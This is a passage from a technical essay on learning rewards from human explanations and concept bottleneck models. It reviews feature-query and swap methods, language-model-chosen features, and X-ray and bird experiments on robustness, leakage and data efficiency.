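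A safer option is to let people say explicitly that a feature made no difference, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did. Even then, the learned feature sometimes still mattered when the stove was off, though it shouldn't have, because randomly chosen questions didn't cover enough of the possible situations.

People may also be unsure which feature decided their choice. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, letting users answer "I don't know" raised the probability assigned to one set of true weights from 0.012 to 0.016 after 40 questions. When the algorithm also tried to predict these answers and avoid questions that would lead to them, the probability fell to 0.003.

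Swapping also assumes that features contribute separately. If a person dislikes full cups near laptops, distance from the laptop may be irrelevant when both cups are empty but decisive when they are full. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Peng and colleagues mention someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

The swap can be impossible in text. A mushroom can take on another mushroom's smell and keep its shape, but there is no simple way to swap the toxicity of two chatbot answers and leave everything else intact. A language model could rewrite the answers, but this might also change their length, tone or accuracy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which limits the method where reward models are most widely used.

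Finally, the inference depends on people trying to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about this. In their setup, a person either simply does the task or tries to teach, and the robot assumes one or the other. If the person isn't teaching, a robot that assumes no teaching is by definition the best match, so one that assumes teaching can do no better. If the person is teaching, this helps the robot that assumes no teaching at least as much as ordinary behaviour would. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

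Milli and Dragan also analysed demonstrations from an experiment with 60 people. Even when people knew that a learner would see their demonstrations, the robot that assumed they weren't teaching did at least as well as the one that assumed they were. The demonstrations were paths across a grid, not descriptions of features, so the result is only a warning. But a person who quickly names the first feature that comes to mind would also violate the assumption that people are teaching.

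### What the mushroom experiments leave untested

As in the FERL experiments, the true rewards were linear functions of the features that the questions covered, so the tests can't show that the features people name are the right ones for a reward.

Peng and colleagues also measured data efficiency more than distribution shift. They chose the training pairs at random, so no irrelevant feature was systematically correlated with a relevant one, and plain comparisons could also separate the features, given enough pairs. Swapping should be more valuable when such a correlation exists. If every tasty mushroom in training is also large, for example, swapping would create pairs in which the tasty mushroom is the smaller one. They didn't test this. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) later adapted the feature questions,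 without the swaps, as a baseline, which recovered little accuracy when such a correlation reversed.

Two controls would help explain the gains. One is to give the plain method more comparisons, since the full method received up to seven answers per pair. The other is to swap features chosen at random. If random swaps also improved the reward, part of the benefit would come from more varied training data rather than from the reasons.

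### Letting a language model pick the features

A language model can choose some of the features for people. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a user describes a task and GPT-4 decides which objects and colours are relevant. For "something that can hold water", these might be pans, bowls and containers. The robot then learns from images that show only the relevant objects. This made the robot more robust to spurious correlations and took much less human time than selecting features by hand. However, the robot learned to imitate demonstrations directly, without a reward model.

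*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li et al., 2024) applied the idea to rewards. Its method, ALGAE, shows OpenAI's GPT-4o a demonstration and the robot's best path under its current reward, then asks for one feature that explains the difference. GPT-4o writes code to compute it, and the robot relearns the reward's weights from the demonstrations. If the robot's new path still differs too much from the demonstration, the process repeats.

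This study did test a form of distribution shift by moving either the goal or the relevant objects after training. The table gives the results for a simulated robot arm when the objects were moved. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Feature that mattered | ALGAE | Model proposes all features at once | Model proposes features and weights | Raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
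| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Orientation of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Rewards learned from the raw state were on average no better than picking a path at random. The two simpler language-model methods also used human concepts, but they tended to include many irrelevant features, and ALGAE did better on three of the four tasks. This suggests that features should be relevant as well as meaningful. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of up to 0.15 from three training runs.

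The experiment also made the right features easy to find. The prompt for the robot arm listed a person, a laptop and the tabletop, and told the language model to consider the robot's position and orientation. These closely match the four features in the table. To decide when to stop, ALGAE compared paths using the true features, which a robot learning from a real user wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgment instead. They also note that the method only works when the features the language model identifies as important are the ones that matter to the user.

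A wrong guess does less damage if the demonstrations can override it. *Masked IRL* tested two ways to handle the parts of the state that a language model lists as irrelevant. One deletes them, and the other, the paper's own method, adds random noise to them and applies a penalty if the reward changes. Adding noise resembles the bold reading, because it gives the supposedly irrelevant parts arbitrary new values, but the penalty still lets the reward depend on them if the demonstrations strongly support it. When the list came from a language model, deletion performed poorly, while the penalty remained effective.

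The list was more accurate when the instruction was clear. With clear instructions, the model kept every relevant part of the state, and 79% of what it kept was relevant. With vague ones such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant parts, and only 53% of what it kept was relevant. When a language model first clarified the vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, 71% of what was kept was relevant, but the share of relevant parts missed rose slightly to 12%.

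On a real robot arm, the penalty reduced the average loss of true reward by 45% compared with a model that received the instructions but no list. With a perfect list, the reduction was 59%.

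## Concept bottleneck models on X-rays and birds

The features in the robot experiments depended on a few coordinates, but nobody can write a formula that finds a bone spur in an X-ray. A model has to learn that kind of concept from examples people have labelled. Concept bottleneck models do this, then make their final prediction from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), and later work usually starts from their version. They trace the idea to systems from 2009 that recognized faces and animals by named attributes. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook those systems in accuracy.

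These models are classifiers that grade X-rays and identify birds, not reward models. Nobody compares two options to train them, and no agent learns to earn a high score from them. The results are relevant to reward models because those also turn a complicated input into a single number and can also learn spurious features. A reward model could first predict whether an answer is accurate or polite and then compute the reward from those predictions, as some reward models for language models now do.

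The analogy is imperfect because there is no agreed list of the properties that make a chatbot's answer good. Radiologists, by contrast, define the severity of knee arthritis by signs such as bone spurs, so they know in advance which concepts a model needs.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Write x for the input, c for its k concepts and y for the answer. One part of the model, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and another part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

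- Independent training fits g and f separately, both on the true concepts. At test time f has to work with g's predictions, including the mistakes.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, with the loss L = answer loss + λ × concept loss.

A very large λ gives the same result as sequential training, and λ = 0 gives a standard model that ignores the concepts. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

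Joint training lets the model adjust the concepts to suit the answer, so what it calls a "bone spur" may no longer match what a radiologist means by the term. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ, the weight on predicting concepts correctly, to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. In the other X-ray models, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

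They also trained a model with concept prediction as an auxiliary loss. Its last layer has to predict the concepts, but its answer doesn't have to be computed from them. This is the most useful comparison for the bottleneck model, because both models receive the same labels and only the bottleneck model has that restriction.

### Knee X-rays

The X-ray data came from a long-running study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues trained on about 21,000 observations and tested on about 11,000 from other patients. The models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts described bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee.

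The table gives the errors for both tasks, measured for X-rays as the root mean square error in grades and for birds as the share of photographs the model misidentified.

| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Concepts as an auxiliary loss | 0.425 | 0.162 |

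On X-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks had about 5% less error than the standard model, a reduction of 0.023. Training with the auxiliary loss and no bottleneck reduced error by 0.016. The remaining difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so most of the gain, and possibly all of it, came from the extra labels.

With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential bottleneck matched the standard model trained on all of them, but it needed more labels. Each X-ray came with ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck used 11 labels for every four that the standard model used. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new data point may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at an image can easily add a few annotations. They didn't report how much data the auxiliary loss would have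 saved.

How the study collected its labels may also have helped the bottleneck. For eight of the ten concepts, radiologists only examined people who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set these concepts to zero for everyone else. A zero can therefore reflect the patient's grades, including grades from later visits, rather than anything a radiologist saw in that X-ray. Koh and colleagues also merged the two lowest grades because the concepts could not separate most of those cases, and dropped eight rare concepts, partly because including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

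The concept labels did make the network represent the radiologists' concepts better. Koh and colleagues fitted a linear function to predict those concepts from the internal activations of the standard model, which was trained on grades alone. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck model.

### Birds

For the second task, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The crowdworkers who labelled the photographs weren't bird experts and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that later evaluations rely on this processed version of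 the dataset.

As a result, the concept labels describe species rather than photographs. Anyone who knows the species can look up all 112 labels in a table with one row per species. The table still shows which species resemble each other and in what respect.

The model that used the concepts as an auxiliary loss had the lowest error, misidentifying 16.2% of the photographs. The standard model misidentified 17.5%, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two bottlenecks about 24%. The concepts therefore improved accuracy as an additional training target, but reduced it when the model had to identify the bird from them alone. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *CBM-Bench* with a different network, where a plain bottleneck identified 70% of birds correctly and a standard model 73%.

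These results fit the information and regularization versions of the claim better than the abstraction version. Koh and colleagues didn't try shuffling the table's rows between species, which could have helped to separate the first two. With shuffled rows, the network would still have had 112 extra targets, but they would no longer have described the birds.

### Switching the backgrounds

The test images in both tasks resembled the training images. To introduce distribution shift, Koh and colleagues created TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own randomly chosen type of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they reassigned the scenes, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

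The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottlenecks each misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential one 49.6%. The bottleneck models were much more accurate than the standard model here, even though they were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that several species share each concept. In training, each species has its own type of scene, so the standard model can learn to identify a robin by the sky behind it. But the researchers kept only concepts that applied to at least ten species, so a concept such as "black wings" appears in front of at least ten types of scene. The correlation between a species and its scene is 1. If all species have equally many photographs, the correlation between a concept shared by ten species and any one of their scenes is 0.31, and for a concept shared by 100 species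 it is 0.07.

Sharing concepts across species doesn't remove the shortcut completely. Each scene still determines the species, and the species determines every concept, so a network could memorize which scenes go with black wings. But it would have to learn ten or more unrelated scenes, whereas the wings are a single visual pattern. The concepts change the inductive bias by making the intended rule simpler than the spurious one. The bottlenecks probably still relied somewhat on the background, since they got about 7% of the concepts wrong on TravelingBirds and only about 3% on the original photographs.

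This explanation doesn't require named concepts, since an algorithm that found visual patterns common to many species might weaken the link with the background just as well. Koh and colleagues also left the model with the auxiliary loss out of this test, although it had done best on ordinary photographs. Learning to predict wing colour might have made that model more robust too, or it might have predicted wing colour correctly and still used the background to identify the species. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the 14-point gain came from the bottleneck and how much from the labels.

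*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a lower error on the same test, 41.6%, for a model that also learns how concepts relate to each other and to the species.

Whether a bottleneck makes a model more robust depends on the concepts and on the kind of shift. Koh and colleagues write that they "do not expect that an arbitrary set of concepts" will make a model more robust. TravelingBirds suited their concepts well, because all 112 described the bird and only the background changed.

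Experiments on Waterbirds, a related dataset, support the warning. Its two classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and most training images of waterbirds show water in the background. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes bottlenecks that had concepts for both the bird and the background, and that relied on the background. Retraining a linear bottleneck with only the bird concepts improved its worst-group performance by about 0.13. Retraining it with only the background concepts left its training performance largely unchanged but lowered its worst-group performance by 0.08 to 0.11.

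Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, expect human concepts to be mostly free of spurious features, because people have formed them in very varied situations. But they also point out that confounders such as the setting of a photograph are human concepts too. For example, "lake" is as much a human concept as "webbed feet". For concepts to improve robustness, someone therefore has to choose the ones that still predict the answer after the shift.

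### When concepts should save data

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which concepts reduce the amount of data a model needs. Suppose the input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and

c = Bx + concept noise,
y = b · c + answer noise.

The matrix B contains the weights that turn the input into k concepts, and the vector b contains the weights that turn the concepts into an answer. The noise in each concept has variance σ_C², and the noise in the answer has variance σ_Y². These symbols are unrelated to the logistic function σ. To keep the algebra simple, b has length 1, and the weights for different concepts are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

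Even a perfect model can't predict the noise, so the analysis concerns the excess error, which is the mean squared error beyond that of the best possible prediction from x. With n training examples, the two approaches compare as follows:

1. The standard model fits d weights directly from x to y. Both kinds of noise affect its training answers, with a total variance of σ_Y² + σ_C². For large n, its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n.
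2. The independent bottleneck first fits d weights for each concept. The answer combines the concepts with weights of total length 1, so mistakes in this stage contribute about dσ_C²/n.
3. The bottleneck then fits k weights from the concepts to the answer, which contributes at most kσ_Y²/n. A further term, from the two kinds of mistake together, shrinks faster and disappears as n grows.

Dividing the bottleneck's excess error by the standard model's gives

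relative excess error ≤ (kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

The advantage comes from the answer noise. The standard model has to estimate d weights in its presence, and the bottleneck only k.

If k = 10, d = 1,000, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most about a tenth of the standard model's excess error. Their total errors differ much less, because neither model can get below 1.1. With 10,000 examples, the total error is about 1.22 for the standard model and 1.11 for the bottleneck.

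Swapping the two noise levels gives (0.001 + 1)/1.1 = 0.91, which removes almost all of the advantage. The bird task may be closer to this case, because a complete list of attributes probably leaves little doubt about the species, while some attributes are hard to see in a photograph. The X-rays don't obviously fit the favourable case either. At least two radiologists assigned each grade and had a procedure for settling major disagreements, but a single radiologist labelled most of the concepts.

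The derivation doesn't require the concepts to be human. Any k low-noise quantities that determined the answer equally well would have the same effect. The bound therefore supports the information version of the claim but has no bearing on the abstraction version.

It also treats concept labels as free. Suppose each concept label costs as much as a new example labeled only with an answer. A developer could then buy 11n answer-only examples for the price of n examples with ten concept labels each. That would reduce the standard model's excess error to 1/11 (0.09) of its previous value, slightly better than the bottleneck's 0.10. The proof favors the bottleneck further by training its two stages on separate datasets of n examples each.

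### Missing concepts

Whenever k is no larger than d, the bound is at most 1 at any noise level, so it can never indicate that a bottleneck does harm, as the bottlenecks did on the ordinary bird photographs. This is because the setup assumes that the input affects the answer only through the concepts. If a concept is missing, the standard model can still learn its effect from x, but a true bottleneck can't.

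In the example above, if the missing concepts account for 0.05 of the variance in the answer, and the ten available concepts can't explain any of that 0.05, the bottleneck's excess error rises by about 0.05. More data won't remove this increase.

| Training examples | Standard model | Bottleneck, all concepts | Bottleneck, some missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
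| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

An incomplete set of concepts still helps when data are scarce. The bottleneck and standard models perform equally well at around 20,000 examples, but at 100,000 the bottleneck has almost five times the standard model's excess error. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derived a formula for a similar linear setting that includes a term for incomplete concepts, and the weight of that term also grows with the number of examples. A comparison at only one dataset size can therefore favour either model.

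Alshami and colleagues observed an extreme case of leakage on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. Bottlenecks that pass on each concept as a plain yes or no predicted 98% of the concepts correctly but only 9% to 10% of the classes, while a standard model reached 77%. Even a classifier given the true concepts got only about 12% of the classes right. Bottlenecks that pass on graded scores for the same 40 concepts reached 71% to 75%, which is possible only if the scores leak information that the concepts don't contain.

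A reward model is more likely to have this problem than an X-ray model. Radiologists can check their list of concepts against the definition of the grade, but a developer listing the qualities of a good answer has no such definition.

### Bayesian analyses

Two later papers seem to contradict Koh and colleagues' bound. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) studies linear networks with one hidden layer. Bayesian learning averages predictions over all plausible sets of weights instead of choosing one set. The error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For large n, the expected error is about λ/n, where λ is a "learning coefficient" that depends on the model (not the λ of joint training).

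In many models, λ is half the number of weights. It can be lower when different weights produce the same output. In a standard two-stage network, for example, doubling the weights of one stage and halving those of the other leaves the output unchanged. Concept labels remove this freedom because they fix what the hidden units compute. For a joint bottleneck with k concepts, d inputs and m outputs, Hayashi and Sawada proved that λ = k(d + m)/2.

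Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, then analysed a network in which only some of the hidden units have concept labels. They proved that its error is no higher than that of the full bottleneck, and they describe the bottleneck as lowering generalization performance. Applying their formulas to 1,000 inputs, one output and ten hidden units gives these coefficients:

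| Model | What the error covers | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Answer | 500 |
| Full bottleneck | Answer and ten concepts | 5,005 |
| Concepts as extra outputs | Answer and ten concepts | 5,005 |
| Bottleneck with five labelled concepts | Answer and five concepts | At most 3,003 |

The full bottleneck looks ten times worse than the standard model because its error includes mistakes about the concepts, which the standard model doesn't predict. The weights that predict the concepts account for 5,000 of the 5,005, and those that turn the concepts into an answer account for the other 5. Koh and colleagues counted only mistakes in the answer, so their results don't contradict this one. The partial bottleneck has fewer concepts to get wrong, so its lower coefficient doesn't imply better answers.

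The comparison between the full bottleneck and the network with concepts as extra outputs is fairer, because both predict the same things. Hayashi and Sawada found that either can do better. In this example, their coefficients are equal if the ten concepts are independent. With 20 hidden units instead of ten, the extra-output network's coefficient is slightly worse, at 5,010. If the concepts overlap so much that five combinations of the inputs determine all ten, the extra-output network's coefficient falls to 2,530, while the bottleneck's stays at about 5,000. So even when no concept is missing, the theory gives no general reason to prefer a bottleneck to an auxiliary loss. These results assume that the test data come from the same source as the training data, so they don't apply to the switched backgrounds.

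Hayashi and Sawada cite experiments in which partial bottlenecks predicted answers more accurately than full ones. This is probably because the unlabelled units can make up for missing concepts. But nothing prevents those units from representing the background instead, which could bring back the shortcut that the shared concepts had weakened.

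## Tests of whether the named concepts do the work

In a bottleneck model, a labelled unit that correctly predicts "black wings" may also encode the species, the beak or the scenery behind the bird. Researchers call this leakage. It makes gains from bottleneck models hard to interpret, because a model may do well for reasons unrelated to the human names of its units.

### How a score carries more than its concept

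Suppose a dataset contains four equally common species, and a model gives each bird a score between 0 and 1 for "black wings".

| Species | Black wings | Red beak | Score for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.85 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.15 |
| D | No | No | 0.05 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the model is right about the wings every time. But each species has its own score, so the final stage can identify all four species from this one number. A correct yes or no would only narrow the choice to two species, which would allow 50% accuracy.

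Joint training encourages such differences. Scoring species B at 0.85 instead of 0.95 raises the concept loss for that bird only from 0.05 to 0.16, and it lets the model tell B from A. Leakage can also occur when the concepts are trained separately, because a model is usually more confident about some species than others.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines two kinds of leakage. Let Cᵢ be a true concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, Cⱼ another concept and Y the answer. I(A; B) is the mutual information, the number of bits A provides about B.

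- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The example has both. The true wing concept provides one bit about the species, and the score provides two. The true wing concept provides no information about the beak, because one of the two black-winged species has a red beak and so does one of the other two. The score provides one bit about the beak, which is enough to determine its colour.

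Real scores are continuous, so researchers have to estimate these quantities or find a substitute. A common substitute is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the concept scores alone. If the probe does much better than a classifier that receives the true concepts, the scores probably contain information beyond the concepts.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The loss requires each unit to predict its concept but does not penalize the unit for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. Their alternative adds this penalty by training the model to predict each unit from its concept label and discouraging any other variation.

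A simpler remedy, rounding the scores to yes or no, stops the leak in the table but doesn't guarantee that the model used the wings. With two rounded concepts, wings and beak, every species still has a unique combination. A model could recognize the species from the scenery and then fill in the matching wing and beak values. Every concept would be correct, but the model would still fail when the scenery changed.

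### Shuffled labels and meaningless names

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested for leakage by shuffling concept labels across images. Each training image received all of another image's concept labels, which preserved the labels' frequencies and combinations but removed their connection to the images. If a model's answers depend on its concepts, retraining it on the shuffled labels should reduce its accuracy to chance.

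The test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 892 concepts. The concept labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Two bottlenecks that pass on only yes-or-no concepts fell to 1.0% accuracy, the level of guessing, and a third design reached 5.0%. But a label-free bottleneck, which passes on continuous scores, reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% for the same kind of model with the correct labels.

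Shuffling destroyed the meaning of the label-free model's 892 scores, but they still varied from image to image, which was apparently enough to identify the object. Correcting the concepts led to the same conclusion. When Park replaced 50 of the predicted concepts with the correct values, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2%, while an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0%.

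The yes-or-no models clearly need informative labels, but those labels may not need to be human concepts. Shuffling labels across images removes all their information, so any useful target would have passed the same test. A better test, which Koh and colleagues didn't try, would be to give each species another species' list of concepts. If a model trained on the swapped lists did equally well on new backgrounds, the meaning of the concepts would have contributed nothing.

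In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) changed the concept names but kept the same images. Bottlenecks that used either random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law as concepts were more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of photographs.

Many recent models start from an image embedding e, a list of numbers from a pretrained network. They compute the concept scores as W_c e and the answer as W_f W_c e, where W_c and W_f are weight matrices. The product W_f W_c is also a matrix, so the whole model is equivalent to a single linear classifier on the embedding. If there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in the embedding, the final stage can completely undo the concept layer. With fewer concepts, some information is lost and the choice of concepts starts to matter. Tapli and colleagues propose a nonlinear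 concept layer, which the final stage can't undo in this way.

Linear models also choose poorly when the list mixes good and bad concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reports an experiment that planted fake concepts in the list, with scores made by adding noise to those of real concepts. With about five concepts per class, linear bottlenecks selected between 42% and 78% of the planted concepts on six datasets. The paper's own method, which combines concepts using decision trees, selected between 0% and 24%. Even without planted concepts, "streetlights and road signs" raised a linear model's predicted probability that a satellite image showed a sea or lake.

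These results mostly concern models whose concept scores come from CLIP or a similar network. Koh and colleagues used human labels and a nonlinear concept predictor, so the success of random strings doesn't discredit their results on X-rays and birds, though the bird labels have a different weakness.

### Where the bird accuracy comes from

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird dataset. The next most common dataset appeared in 22, and the knee X-rays in six. A problem with the bird labels therefore affects much of the evidence about these models.

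*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares each photograph's original concept labels with the labels assigned to every bird of that species. The two agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on 84% when the annotator was certain. They can differ, for example, when a bird's legs are hidden or when a female lacks the markings that most photographs of her species show.

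A model that predicted only what was visible would therefore match the shared labels about 82% of the time. The bottlenecks in the audit matched about 95% of the time, which suggests they recognize the species, or something close to it, and predict its typical features. Some of the difference may come from annotators' mistakes, since only one crowdworker labelled each photograph.

The audit also measured how well the concepts can identify a species. The best classifier given only each photograph's original labels, without the image, was right 37.5% of the time, whereas common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a model can detect gradations that a yes-or-no label omits, but the large gap still needs explaining.

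The audit tested where the extra accuracy came from by limiting how much of the image each concept score could depend on. A probe then predicted the species from the scores.

| Area behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

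Moving from the whole image to the largest patch lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Most of the lost information was therefore not needed to predict the concepts, although some of it may have been legitimate, since a small patch can't show a bird's overall shape. Changing the network may also have affected accuracy in ways unrelated to patch size.

When the patch-based model also trained on the species labels, its accuracy at naming bird species rose from 43% to 55%, but its accuracy on the concepts that describe the birds fell from 90% to 71%.

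Even with small patches, a score didn't always depend on the right part of the bird. In the model trained on shared labels, the strongest evidence for a concept was near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts, but only 18% of the time for body concepts. Much of the evidence for body, wing and tail concepts came from the head, which is often the easiest part to recognize a species by. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

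Blurring parts of the image confirmed this. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.76 on average, while blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.14. A second design represents each concept by a vector and can pass on more information than its concept scores show. In this design, blurring the relevant part lowered its concept scores by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

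These findings make the bottlenecks' 14-point gain on switched backgrounds harder to interpret, but they don't erase it. A bird's head stays the same when the background changes, so a "wing colour" score that actually depends on the head can still be more robust than a classifier that depends on the sky. In that case, the shared labels helped by directing the model towards the bird, and the meaning of "wing colour" mattered little. This is easy to reconcile with the information version of the claim, but not with the abstraction version.

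### The case for leakage

When the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is, removing leakage deprives the model of information that the list omits. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the model needs some way to use this information, and that leakage can provide one without making the model impossible to understand or correct.

The main example uses only 22 bird concepts. A strict bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds, and a hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%. The hybrid predicted the 22 concepts almost as well as the strict model and used them in much the same way. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two strict models from different training runs.

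This similarity depended on an extra loss that trained the hybrid to answer correctly when the true concepts replaced its predicted ones. Without this loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means that the leaked part contains all the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack. Localization means that the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept.

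These conditions are too weak to make corrections safe. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that correcting a concept can make predictions arbitrarily worse even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. For example, suppose a model often mistakes dark grey wings for black, and its final stage has learned that "black wings" together with a certain leaked signal means a grey-winged species. Correcting "black wings" to "no" gives the final stage a combination it has never seen, which can lead it to predict the wrong species.

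Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in random order. With the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91% of the sequences the model at some point did worse than it had with no corrections. A further loss, which penalizes each harmful correction, reduced this to 51%. Most of the declines were small, and all the models identified about 78% of the birds.

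The defence of leakage is convincing as advice on building an accurate model, but it weakens the claim that human concepts cause the accuracy. The hybrid's 26-point advantage came from information that the 22 named concepts didn't supply. Espinosa Zarlenga also doesn't try to refute the concern that leakage lets a model learn shortcuts, arguing that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general. But the risk of shortcuts is the central concern for a reward model that has to work in new situations.

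### Robustness depends on which concepts

Tests on altered images don't show a general advantage for bottlenecks. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to reconcile two earlier studies. One found that bottlenecks resist adversarial attacks better than standard models, and the other found that concept predictions are fragile. They used an image generator with its own layer of concepts and altered its pictures in two ways. Geometric changes added noise to the generator's input, which changed the whole picture gradually. Semantic changes flipped some of the generator's concepts, such as a colour.

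On birds, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than a standard model with the same underlying network, at every strength of both kinds of change. After correction for the number of tests, the difference remained significant only when five of the 15 concepts were flipped. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes such as animals and vehicles, both models' predictions almost never changed.

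This is weak evidence that bottlenecks are more fragile. Each comparison used five samples of 200 images, and a changed prediction isn't always a mistake, because flipping five visible attributes may change the true species. The experiment also didn't reverse a correlation from training, so it can't show which model relied more on spurious features. But it counts against the idea that human concepts automatically make a classifier stable. In further tests, Zhang and colleagues found that which model did better depended on how similar the classes were and how many relevant concepts the bottleneck had.

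The Waterbirds experiment described earlier does reverse a correlation, because its hardest test images show waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. One bottleneck was retrained on bird concepts alone and another on background concepts alone. Both were linear and used only concepts that people can name. They differed only in which concepts they used, yet their scores on the worst combination of bird and background differed by more than 0.2.

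Accuracy also depends on how a model combines its concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* compares a linear bottleneck with a tree-based one on Waterbirds, using concepts from the same initial list. With about five concepts per class, the linear bottleneck had an accuracy of 0.575, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the tree-based one had 0.677. With ten concepts, the accuracies were closer, at 0.678 and 0.704.

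To choose concepts that will stay useful after a shift, someone has to know that backgrounds will change but beaks won't. The same person could use this knowledge without concepts, by cutting the birds out of the photographs and training a standard model on the cutouts. Comparing the bottleneck that has only bird concepts with this model would be fairer than comparing it with a standard model whose images still include the lake.

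## Reward models built from named qualities and written criteria

A reward model for text can use the same design as the bird and X-ray models, with named qualities such as correctness and safety as its concepts. Developers can also use criteria written for a single question. For example, if a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, one criterion might be that the answer mentions limewater turning milky.

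### A weighted sum of ten qualities

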